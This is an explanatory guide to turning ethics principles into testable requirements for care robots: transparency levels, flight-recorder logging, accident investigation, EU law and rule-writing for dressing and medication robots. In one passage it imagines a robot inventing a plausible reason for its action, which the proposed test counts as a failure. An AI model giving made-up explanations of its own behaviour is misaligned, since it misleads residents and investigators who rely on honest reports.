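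The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, publishes such a standard for transparency, IEEE 7001. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and quotes its aim, which has almost the same wording as UNESCO's paragraph. UNESCO added safety, which no single standard covers for a care robot.

A technical standard can give the team a way to measure whether a design meets a requirement, but manufacturers are usually free to ignore it. They must comply with laws, which often don't set a numerical threshold.

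### Five scales for transparency

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. When a system fails to detect a fall, a resident, an engineer and a barrister need different information about it, so the standard has a separate scale for each of five stakeholder groups.

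| Group | Example of a lower level | Example of a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual describes how the robot behaves (1) | The robot answers "what would you do if…?" (4) |
| The public and bystanders | The robot identifies itself as a machine (1) | People can see where its sensors are and find out what data it stores (2) |
| Safety certifiers | Documents describe the system and how the maker validated it (2) | Certifiers also receive a simulation of the robot (3) |
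| Accident investigators | A device records the robot's surroundings (1) | The log includes the reasons for the robot's decisions (4) |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | The maker has a certified quality management system (1) | The maker keeps full audit trails, including for ethical risk assessment (4) |

Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a feature, and the assessor only has to determine whether the system demonstrably has it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already offered, and made some of the higher levels depend on techniques that were still being researched.

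Each level on the investigators' scale includes everything in the levels below it. The users' scale is not cumulative, so a designer can provide an interactive guide (level 2) without a manual (level 1). The draft did not define level 5 for users.

This is more specific than most alternatives. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that two other frameworks for assessing transparency mainly offered high-level questions, and it called for more quantifiable metrics.

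The definitions in the table come from the draft and its examples, so a team should take the exact wording from the published standard. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that the published standard has the same five groups, with five levels for each. The 2021 edition still appears to be current, since *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey from July 2026, cites it.

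### Specifying and assessing a level

A team can use IEEE 7001 to specify a transparency level for each group before designing a robot, or to assess the levels an existing robot offers. Either way, the result is five levels, each supported by a reason or evidence. Winfield and colleagues recommend using an ethical risk assessment, such as the one in BS 8611, to help choose the levels.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company that makes vacuum-cleaning robots for hospitals and care homes. The company specifies levels 1 and 2 for both users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It also records its reasons for not going higher. For investigators, it considers the higher levels unnecessary because the cleaner has few behaviours and does not learn. This record is useful because the reason would no longer hold for a later model that does learn.

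A robot complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a decent manual alone would be enough. Winfield and colleagues accept that stating only "compliant with P7001" would be misleading. A care home that sees a similar claim in a brochure should ask for the results for all five groups.

In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, researchers used IEEE 7001 to design one version of a service robot for an experiment. They gave people more and better information during the interaction and added explanatory gestures and signs in the room. This shows that designers can implement the standard's levels directly, but not that the levels are the right ones for people with dementia.

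### A resident asks the robot why

Suppose a resident who is expecting her tablets asks the care-home robot why it rolled past her. At level 3 on the users' scale, the robot has a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in speech or text. It might say, "Your tablets are for six o'clock, and it is only five."

The team specifies level 1 for the carers, who can use a manual, and level 3 for the residents, many of whom cannot. Its requirement, with illustrative numbers, could be:

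> When someone asks the robot about an action it took in the last 2 minutes, the robot answers within 3 seconds, in speech and on its screen, in one sentence of at most 15 words. The sentence gives the reason recorded in the robot's log.

A tester stages 60 events, such as a skipped delivery or a detour, and compares the robot's answer about each one with the log. A robot that invents a plausible reason fails, because the definition of transparency requires honesty. To check whether people understand the answers, the tester plays five to each of 20 residents and relatives and asks them what the robot was doing. The team might set the pass mark at 80 correct accounts out of 100. Neither pass mark comes from IEEE 7001, which only establishes that the function exists.

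Level 4 is harder to satisfy truthfully. A resident might ask, "What would you do if I fell in the bathroom?" The robot's camera is off there, so "I would call a carer" is true only if she presses her pendant, the second source for the alarm. A better answer is "I cannot see you in there, so press your pendant." The tester can check such answers by asking the question and then having an actor stage the fall.

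A robot that scores well on these tests fulfils only part of the purpose of transparency. The standard's drafters hoped transparency would help users judge how far to trust a robot, but they also cite research in which explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. A resident who gets a clear answer every time may come to believe the robot notices everything. The team could also ask residents what the robot *can't* do, and treat a rise in wrong answers over the first three months as a fault.

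### An investigator looks into a missed fall

At 14:06 the robot passes a resident lying on the lounge carpet and raises no alarm. A carer finds her at 14:40. The levels set for investigators determine how much anyone can learn about those 34 minutes.

| Level | What the robot provides | What the investigator finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the surroundings | Somebody was lying two metres from the robot |
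| 2 | Time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs | The camera was working, and nobody had cancelled an alarm |
| 3 | The robot's main decisions, in a log that follows an open or industry standard | The robot classed the shape as a blanket |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It gave a 41% chance that the shape was a person, and the alarm threshold was 50% |
| 5 | Tools for viewing the log | The same thing nearly happened on two earlier afternoons |

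Level 4 is a sensible target for this robot, although level 3 was enough for the vacuum cleaner, because it is the lowest level at which the investigator can tell a poor detector from a good one with a badly chosen threshold.

Level 1 conflicts with the team's earlier privacy compromise, under which the robot keeps video only from around the time of an alarm. A missed fall triggers no alarm, so the robot would keep no video of it. The faceless outlines that the robot stores for 30 days would let an investigator replay the scene, but an assessor might not accept them as a recording of the surroundings. The team should settle whether they qualify before it builds the recorder.

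### The ethical black box

Traceability, which the OECD also calls for, depends on a recorder designed for the purpose. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which they named the ethical black box. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) published a draft open standard for it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. Winfield (2022) acknowledges in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that the draft is incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

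The recorder keeps one record about the robot, including its maker and the name and contact details of a responsible person. A second record describes the contents of the memory. The remaining records hold the robot's operating data, such as motor positions, battery level, sounds, camera images and decisions. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest operating data records.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues suggest that the recorder could also help the robot answer a resident who asks "why did you just do that?", but they note that the robot would then have to read from the recorder, which breaks the one-way rule. A team that wants both one-way data flow and explanations can give the answering function its own copy of the recent data.

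Three details of the draft need tightening before it can support a requirement.

- In the operating records, the sensor, motor and decision fields are all optional, including the one for a decision and its reason. A recorder could follow the format and log little more than the time. To reach level 4 of IEEE 7001, the team has to make that field compulsory.
- The checksum that protects each record uses a non-cryptographic function. It can reveal accidental damage, but somebody who alters a record can simply calculate a new checksum. Evidence that may end up in court needs a digital signature or a similar safeguard.
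- The draft does not fix how often the recorder writes. The team requires the robot to stop within 1.0 second, and a recorder that writes once a second could not distinguish a stop in 0.6 seconds from one in 1.4. Writing 20 times a second would time the stop to within about 0.05 seconds.

Storage is not a serious obstacle to faster logging. At 200 bytes per record and without images, 20 records a second come to about 350 megabytes a day, or just over 10 gigabytes in 30 days. The retention period matters a great deal, however. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's event recorder as little as 30 seconds. Unlike a crashed aircraft, a care robot may go back to work five minutes after missing a fall, and the family may not complain for three weeks. The robot should therefore let a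 carer lock the records of an incident so that later data cannot overwrite them.

### What the staged accidents showed

Winfield, Winkle and colleagues first worked through an invented case. An elderly woman named Rose slips off a chair in her kitchen, and her robot wanders about the flat without calling for help. The investigators interview witnesses, read the log and draw a graph of causes. For each link in the graph, they ask whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one.

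According to the log, the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's communications hub and had asked aloud for help, which Rose presumably did not understand. A cleaner's disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's sensors as well. The robot did not cause the fall, but every way of raising an alarm failed. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked anyway because its signal also went through the hub.

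That last finding applies to the care-home robot. Its pendant is supposed to raise alarms independently of the robot, but if the two share a wireless network, a single network fault disables both. The team can add a test in which someone switches off the network and presses the pendant. It can also follow a recommendation from Rose's case by sending lost-connection warnings to a maintenance engineer instead of the resident.

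The same researchers then staged accidents with real robots in RoboTIPS, a British project. In a pilot in April 2022, volunteers acted out a version of Rose's story with a humanoid Pepper robot, and two investigators who did not know the script examined the scene, the witnesses and the log. Two other investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety, took part in the full event that July. Both pairs correctly worked out the robot's role, according to Winfield and the project's site. In June 2023 another group investigated a toy dog whose behaviour had distressed a girl, and traced the change to a software virus. The team acted out only the investigation, not the harm to the child.

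*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. In the story, Paul lifts boxes in a mock warehouse wearing an exoskeleton, which is a powered frame worn on the body. He scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul then goes back to work alone, the exoskeleton loses power, and a box hits him in the face.

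The log was least helpful where the witnesses disagreed. Paul denied pushing his colleague, and the recorded arm positions showed no movement at the time. But an unplanned fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the wearer's muscle sensors. The investigators leaned towards Paul's account but could not be confident of it. They were highly confident about the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero when the power failed.

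Winfield and colleagues call those zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, yet they also report that a faulty recorder could produce the same pattern. They propose a "heartbeat", a regular log entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. This would be a good requirement for the care-home robot, with an alert to the maintenance engineer if, say, ten seconds pass without an entry. The investigators also struggled to interpret the raw data and wanted a tool to plot or replay them, which level 5 of IEEE 7001 provides. They wished they had read the log before the interviews, but warned that a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

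These exercises show that investigators can use a recorder and that staging an accident exposes gaps in the recorder's design. No team tried to solve the same case without a recorder, so it is unclear how much one improves an investigation. The groups were also small and not always independent. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written the investigation method four years earlier. A manufacturer can still run a similar exercise cheaply by staging a missed fall before launch and giving the log to someone from outside the project.

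### From stakeholders' values to requirements

IEEE 7001 helps once a team knows that it wants transparency. IEEE 7000, also from 2021, sets out a process for finding out what people value. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

The team first describes how the system will work and whom it will affect. It then asks those people, or their representatives, about the values at stake. The standard prescribes several ethical viewpoints for this conversation, including the system's benefits and harms, its effect on people's character, and the duties involved. The team groups the answers into core values, ranks them and has senior managers approve the ranking. It writes *ethical value requirements* for each value and derives system requirements from them, using a risk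 assessment to decide how strong the controls should be. The team records its decisions throughout the process and shares suitable information about them with stakeholders.

Take the resident who stopped walking to the lounge once the robot began bringing her tablets.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value | Independence |
| What supports or undermines it here | Walking to the lounge supports it; delivery to the chair by default undermines it |
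| Ethical value requirement | The robot does not reduce how much residents walk by choice |
| System requirement | For residents who can walk, the robot offers tablets in the lounge and comes to the room only on request |
| Measure | After eight weeks, these residents' average daily steps are no more than 10% below the earlier figure |

The step count is a proxy for independence. A resident who walks just as far but no longer decides when has lost some independence, and the count won't show it. The count can also drop because a cold February keeps everyone indoors, which could be mistaken for a failure, so the team needs a comparison group or figures from the previous winter. Asking the residents whether they still do what they want to do would cover some of what the pedometer misses.

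IEEE 7000 leaves the organisation to set the numerical criteria and the final ranking of values. A company could follow every step, rank convenience above independence and still conform, although an outsider could see from its records what it had done.

### Safety, failure and impact

UNESCO's paragraph also mentions levels of safety. The main safety standard for a robot of this kind is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, namely mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people, but not toys or medical robots. Winfield and colleagues explain that the hazards it covers include robot motion, battery charging, wrong autonomous decisions and people's failure to notice the robot. It does not cover ethical hazards, so it complements BS 8611. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*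 that a companion report from 2019 gives guidance on applying ISO 13482.

ISO 13482 uses the performance levels in ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine control systems. These levels grade a safety function from *a* to *e* by how often it may fail dangerously. Level *d* allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Since 500 robots running continuously accumulate 4.38 million hours a year, the manufacturer could see up to four such failures annually. The team can complete the stop requirement by adding a performance level, because 60 successful button presses are too few to show that failures are this rare.

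| Standard | Edition | Use to the team | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | 2021 | A process from values to requirements | Which values come first |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Levels of transparency for five groups | How good an explanation has to be |
| IEEE 7009 | 2024 | Methods for making autonomous systems fail safely | What counts as safe in this building |
| ISO 13482 | 2014, with a revision for service robots in progress or newly issued | Safety requirements for care robots | Ethical hazards |
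| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society | Limits on acceptable impact |
| ISO/IEC TR 24368 | 2022 | An overview of ethical and societal concerns | All requirements, since it is an informative report |

IEEE 7009 addresses what a system does when part of it fails. The exoskeleton investigators found that a loss of power could lock the frame around its wearer and recommended a mechanism to prevent this. The corresponding test for the care-home robot is to cut its power while it carries a full load on a ramp. The brakes should hold, and a carer should still be able to release them.

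ISO/IEC 42005 is the standard closest to UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. A manufacturer that has completed an assessment under one will have most of the material for the other, and buyers outside the public sector may be more familiar with an ISO document. TR 24368 is mainly useful for finding concerns the team has overlooked.

None of these standards contains a figure for the fall detector. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, note that AI systems make less predictable errors than conventional software, so one successful demonstration proves little. The team set its own requirement that the detector miss at most 2% of falls among wheelchair users. To claim this with 95% confidence, the team needs 149 staged falls without a miss (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049), or 236 with one miss. It needs a separate set of the same size for residents who walk. Actors falling onto mats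 may also fall differently from an 88-year-old woman, and more trials would not correct for that.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns several of these principles into legal duties, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. That class has two main categories. The first is AI with a use on a list of sensitive uses, which includes recognising emotions, so a robot that judges a resident's mood from her face would probably qualify. The second is AI that is itself a product that EU product law requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. Software that detects people so that the robot can brake is a plausible example.

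The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A mood-reading function could therefore subject the robot to these duties eight months before its braking system would.

| Article | Duty | What the law leaves to the team |
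|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | The system logs events automatically, and the provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Which details an investigator will need |
| 13 | The instructions tell the organisation using the system about its accuracy, limits and oversight | How accurate the system has to be for this use |
| 14 | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure | How quickly it stops |
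| 50 | People learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious | How to inform someone who forgets |

Article 14 is the closest legal counterpart to the OECD's clause on override. It also requires that the people overseeing a system can stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The team can time whether the robot halts in one second, but that doesn't show whether a tired carer on a night shift would question its judgement. They could test this by having the robot raise some false alarms during training and counting how many the carers catch.

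Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk, and its duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2026. People must be told by their first interaction at the latest, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. A robot that identified itself as AI only once might comply with the article and still leave a resident believing that it is her sister.

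The six-month minimum for logs could also conflict with the team's privacy compromise, which deletes the outlines after 30 days. The Act allows for other rules in data protection law. The team can also reduce the conflict by separating the event log from the sensor data. It can then keep an entry such as "14:06, shape classed as blanket, 41%" for six months or longer without keeping any picture of the resident.

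### The Machinery Regulation and the Council of Europe convention

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, so a manufacturer finishing a robot in late 2026 should already be designing for it. Its retention periods are longer than the AI Act's. A machine with a software-based safety system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. The log of safety software versions covers five years. The decision data serve only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this duty would not help a resident's daughter dispute a fall report.

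The Regulation also covers some matters that BS 8611 treats as ethical. Designers have to prevent psychological stress caused by interaction with a machine that shares people's space. A machine whose behaviour evolves by itself should, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. An outside body must also assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and whose behaviour evolves. The Regulation and the AI Act overlap here, so the manufacturer should check the amended text of both to see which governs a particular component.

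The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human dignity, transparency, oversight, accountability and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. It binds states and mainly concerns AI that public authorities, or private firms acting on their behalf, use. For other private uses, each state decides how to address the risks. The convention therefore applies more directly to a municipal care home than to a private one.

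The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, before it enters into force. It was still unratified in March 2026, and the Council's treaty office lists any later ratifications. Even once in force, the convention will affect the manufacturer mainly through national law and public contracts.

### Which principles the law covers

*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) matches the principles with 74 kinds of regulatory requirement found in AI rules around the world. Giardini and Fritz did the matching for Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules. After the 2024 revision, 32% of the requirements matched accountability, up 8 percentage points, while the share matching robustness, security and safety fell by 7 points.

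This shift occurred because the OECD moved risk management from its robustness principle to its accountability principle, which changed how legal requirements were matched to the principles. No legislature had changed a law. In Canada, the same move cut the share for robustness by 19 percentage points. The figures are a reasonable guide to how much lawmakers concentrate on assessing, managing, monitoring and reporting risk. However, they reveal little about how well the law protects people, because a duty to file a form and a duty to fit a brake each count as one requirement.

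Some of the team's requirements have little or no legal support. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not limit the electricity a care robot uses, and they do not require the manufacturer to compare the robot with a pressure mat or to assume that a home will keep its night staff. The team sets its own pass marks for these requirements. The manufacturer can write them into the sales contract, which would give the care home a way to enforce them.

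## Writing rules for a particular agent

Besides setting measurable criteria for the finished robot, the team has to decide what the robot does at particular moments, such as when a resident refuses her tablets. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a five-stage process for writing rules for such moments. They call these SLEEC rules because each expresses a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm.

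SLEEC rules have the same "when this happens, do that" form as the care home's bathroom rule. A defeater is an "unless" clause that switches a rule off or changes its response, such as "unless a fall alarm is active". This pattern is close to everyday speech, but Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) found in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that it also translates into classical logic, so software can check a set of rules for contradictions.

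### Who takes part and what each stage produces

In this process, engineers work with people who rarely write requirements, including users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. Roboticists explain what the machine can sense and do, and the others consider how that could affect the people around it. Empathy has to come from these participants, because Townsend and colleagues do not expect to build it into the robot.

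| Stage | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identify the principles that matter for this agent in this setting | An unranked list of principles |
| 2 | Choose proxies for the principles and link them to the agent's capabilities | A map of the links, and preliminary rules |
| 3 | Ask how each preliminary rule could harm someone or breach a norm | A list of concerns |
| 4 | Find concerns that conflict, and decide which should prevail | Priorities, and the first defeaters |
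| 5 | Label the rule, record its effect on each principle and look for new concerns | A complex rule, meaning a preliminary rule with its defeaters |

The team takes one preliminary rule at a time through stages 3 to 5. If the complex rule raises a new concern, the team takes it back to stage 3. When nobody has anything to add, the team moves on to the next preliminary rule.

### From principles to preliminary rules

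The worked example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It has cameras, a voice and a touch screen, and it can open and close the curtains, switch the lights on and off and monitor the house's temperature. The user wears a smartwatch that detects falls. The Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)* describes how the robot also monitors her well-being by looking for distress in her speech and facial expressions.

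In stage 1, a team can reuse the principles it found in the OECD and UNESCO texts. Townsend and colleagues add seven duties listed by the British philosopher W. D. Ross: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, avoiding harm, doing good, self-improvement and justice. Like Ross, they leave the list unranked, because they think the importance of a principle depends on the setting. Their dressing example mainly uses autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm.

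A proxy is a concrete stand-in for a principle. In stage 2, the three principles produce six:

- For autonomy, the proxies are the user's assent and her instructions.
- For avoiding harm, they are her physical and her psychological health.
- For privacy, they are protection from intrusion while she is undressed and sound handling of her data.

The participants then link each proxy to the robot's capabilities. They ask what the principle covers, what it consists of, what it protects in this case and how this robot could put it into practice. Voice recognition serves autonomy because it lets the user give instructions and assent. Calling the support team serves her health, and the robot can do this by voice alone because she may be undressed.

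A proxy never covers the whole principle, as Townsend and colleagues say of privacy. Assent is a particularly weak proxy for autonomy. A user with dementia may say "yes" to everything the robot proposes, and a robot that checks only for that word will record that it fully respected her wishes even when she did not want what it proposed.

The map leads to preliminary rules such as these:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
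- When the robot cannot find a garment, it tells the user.
- When the user is distressed and fully dressed, the robot makes a video call to the support team.

### The curtain rule

The first of these rules respects autonomy, because the robot does as the user asks. In stage 3, somebody points out that the user may be undressed when she asks, so privacy becomes a concern. In stage 4, the participants decide that privacy matters more than obedience while a person is dressing, and they add a defeater: if she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why.

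In stage 5, they review the rule and notice that a refusal could upset her badly. They rate this harm as severe and add a second defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if she is highly distressed.

| Clause | Principle behind it | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains on request | Autonomy | (Starting point) |
| Unless she is undressed: keep them closed and explain | Privacy | Better for privacy and explainability, worse for autonomy and psychological health |
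| Unless she is highly distressed: open them | Avoiding psychological harm | Better for autonomy and psychological health, worse for privacy |

The second defeater applies only to a user who is both undressed and highly distressed. If she is dressed, the robot opens the curtains whatever her mood.

Townsend and colleagues call a principle's importance in a given setting its "salience", and they rely on the considered judgement of stakeholders to determine it. They present the dressing robot as a proof of concept and do not report who ranked privacy above autonomy, how many people took part or whether anyone disagreed. Their stated reason for the ranking, that privacy is salient when someone is dressing, also mostly restates the decision. They give a better reason for the second defeater, because they identify a particular harm and rate its severity.

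The ordering is open to challenge because the privacy at stake is the user's own. An adult who knows she is undressed and wants daylight has decided how much her privacy is worth to her. Under the rule, she gets her way only if she becomes highly distressed, which puts calm users at a disadvantage. A better defeater might have the robot say, "You are not dressed yet. Shall I still open them?" and then follow her answer. The team could keep the refusal for a user who cannot understand the question, or for a room she shares with someone else.

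The second defeater also depends on how well the robot recognises distress. Suppose the user asks for the curtains 100 times while undressed and is highly distressed on 5 of those occasions. The robot detects her distress 80% of the time, but it also mistakenly detects distress in 10% of the other cases. It then opens the curtains 4 times when she is highly distressed and 9 or 10 times when she is not. About 70% of the openings would override her privacy when she was not highly distressed. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever a defeater depends on a rare condition that the robot detects imperfectly.

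Other defeaters depend on the building and its surroundings. In another of the paper's rules, the robot closes the curtains before dressing the user, unless she lives on the third floor or above. That exception no longer protects her privacy if a developer builds a block of flats across the street, so a rule with such a clause needs an owner who will notice construction nearby.

### Capabilities that rules require, and duties that capabilities create

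The robot can apply the finished curtain rule only if it can tell whether the user is undressed and whether she is highly distressed. A camera could detect undress, but the robot would then be examining her naked body to protect her from the neighbours' view. A less intrusive option is for the team to have the robot track its own progress through the task. If it has taken off her nightdress and has not yet put on her shirt, she is undressed.

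Townsend and colleagues also point out that detecting distress involves emotion recognition, which may bring a legal duty to tell the user, so they add a rule that the robot informs her. They then compare two kinds of motion sensor. An infrared or ultrasound sensor has limited consequences for privacy, while a camera raises greater concerns, even if both serve the same purpose. A team that fits a camera because it is cheap may therefore have to write more rules than it expected.

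*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for ALMI, a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The researchers chose ALMI's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The rule was dangerous until the robot gained a new capability. If ALMI finds the user on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes, unless she does not assent. This rule also uses assent as a proxy for autonomy.

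An unconscious user cannot assent, so the original rule would stop the robot from calling for help when she needed it most. The revised defeater applies only if she is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore has to find out whether she is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

An agent may also need certain capabilities to comply with the law. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital robot that examines patients and collects their data. Stakeholders could recommend that the robot also be able to delete a patient's data, so that it complies with privacy law.

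A team may revise the rules and the robot's capabilities in turn several times, for example by adding or removing a sensor. Calinescu and colleagues accept that the two may never be compatible. The missing capability may be impossible or too expensive, the stakeholders may not agree, or the robot may no longer be useful once the team has removed everything objectionable. In those cases the researchers recommend halting the project, which they consider a good outcome.

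### A user refuses her medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) considers a harder conflict, in which a care robot reminds a user to take her medicine and she refuses. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, but preventing harm is a reason to make sure she takes it.

They analyse the case with a decision ladder, a diagram based on the work of Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people control complex machines. It looks like a stepladder. The left leg goes up from an alert, through the available information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker predicts consequences and compares the options with the goals. The right leg goes down from the chosen goal, through tasks and procedures, to an action.

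The ladder's levels correspond to kinds of thinking, with automatic reactions at the bottom, familiar rules in the middle and reasoning about unfamiliar situations at the top. Experts often take shortcuts across it instead of climbing all the way. For example, a nurse who knows that a resident always refuses tablets before breakfast comes back afterwards.

A timer starts the process. The robot notifies the user, records her refusal and checks what kind of medicine it is. People decide in advance when to respect her autonomy and when to prevent harm. That decision is at the top of the rules, with a separate branch below it for each outcome, so the robot only has to determine which branch applies.

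Townsend and colleagues reserve the top of the ladder for people partly because autonomous agents could not yet reason about context and consequences. That argument is weaker now, since agents built on language models routinely do so. A stronger argument is that a person can answer for the choice afterwards, as UNESCO expects.

The outcome depends on whether the medicine is critical and whether it is urgent. A medicine is critical if the user's health may suffer significantly without it, as with insulin for a person with diabetes but not a vitamin tablet. It is urgent if it cannot wait, as with an asthma inhaler, whereas an antibiotic can wait a little. Townsend and colleagues write four rules in English and then combine them into two in a formal language that software can process, but the English and formal versions do not quite match.

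| Medicine she refuses | Rule in English | Rule in code |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Administer it and call support immediately | Do both within 1 minute |
| Critical, medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then do both | Do both within 1 minute |
| Critical, low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then do both | Do both at any time within 2 hours |
| Not critical, fewer than 10 refusals | Do not administer it; count the refusal | Count the refusal |
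| Not critical, 10 refusals | Call support and restart the count | Call support and restart the count |

The decision ladder describes a medicine that the user needs within two hours, but under the English rule the robot first waits two hours, which uses up all the available time. The code handles this correctly only for low urgency. It treats a medicine of medium urgency like an inhaler, because its defeater applies when urgency is *below medium* but should apply when it is *below high*.

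The code for non-critical medicines also omits the instruction not to administer them when the user refuses. The English rule refers to consecutive refusals, but the code doesn't restart the count when the user accepts a tablet. Unless another part of the software does, ten refused vitamins spread over a year would bring in the support team. A check for contradictions could miss all of these errors, because a rule can be consistent and still differ from what its writers meant. The team should therefore have a nurse go through the coded rules case by case, using a table like this one.

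The researchers themselves ranked harm above autonomy for critical medicines to illustrate the method, and they do not claim that this choice is morally correct. They leave gathering stakeholders' views to future work, and suggest interviewing experts such as doctors, nurses and carers. They recommend that the people who will make the choice use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing as if you did not know what your own position would be. A participant would have to accept the rule both as a confused resident who refuses her insulin by mistake and as a lucid one who refuses it after thinking it over.

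That exercise exposes a gap in the rules, which treat both residents alike. An adult who understands the consequences can generally refuse even life-saving treatment, but none of the four rules depends on whether the patient understands them. The rules also leave unclear whether "administer", once a patient has refused, means merely offering the tablet again or putting it in her mouth, which would be assault.

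The care-home team can avoid most of this by changing what the robot does:

> When a resident refuses a medicine, the robot keeps it locked away and tells a nurse within 10 minutes, or within 1 minute if the care plan marks the medicine as urgent.

Under this rule, urgency affects only how quickly a person arrives. The nurse can find out whether the resident understands the risk and why she refused. The decision about treatment stays with people, as UNESCO wants. The rule works only if a nurse is available, so a home with nobody on duty at night would need a different one.

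### Values in the same model as other requirements

Rules like these can end up in a separate document that engineers rarely open. To prevent this, *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) records values as "normative goals" in the same model as the system's other goals. Each normative goal has fields for its source, principle and proxy. For the goal of obtaining consent to monitoring, for example, the sources are data-protection law and medical ethics, the principle is autonomy and the proxy is consent. Software translates the goals into SLEEC rules, so an engineer who wants to change a rule can trace it back to the reason for it.

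The method was tried on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The software that checks the rules found that when a patient who was outdoors restricted her consent, one rule required the system to stop tracking her and another required it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them, and they removed the restriction on tracking outdoors.

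The method revealed a real conflict and made the trade-off visible, but the outcome is troubling because no patient took part and the system still collects data the patient no longer wants collected. Anonymising the data reduces the harm but does not restore her consent. Calinescu and colleagues would more likely treat this as a missing capability. On that view, if the sensors cannot stop when the patient asks, the team should redesign them or halt the project.

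The template may also be too simple to capture users' values. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) points out that existing methods assume users' moral values fit into a finite set of universal categories. A resident might refuse help with dressing because her late husband used to do up her buttons, and it is not obvious which category that belongs in. The paper proposes using role-playing games to build a moral profile of users early in a project.

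### Language models as assistants

Bringing a lawyer, a nurse and several residents together is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models for parts of the work. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) used four copies of a model to produce ethical requirements. One copy wrote the requirements, one checked their quality, one criticised them as an "ethics advocate" and one documented the result. The researchers also tried using a single copy of the same model with a single prompt.

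The test used two applications, one that translates Saudi sign language and one that detects fake reviews. For each, a 30- to 40-minute interview with a researcher who knew the topic produced a list of requirements for comparison.

| | Sign-language app | Fake-review detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements from the interview | 13 | 8 |
| Found by the four agents | 7 (53.8%) | 7 (87.5%) |
| Found by the single prompt | 8 (61.5%) | 6 (75.0%) |
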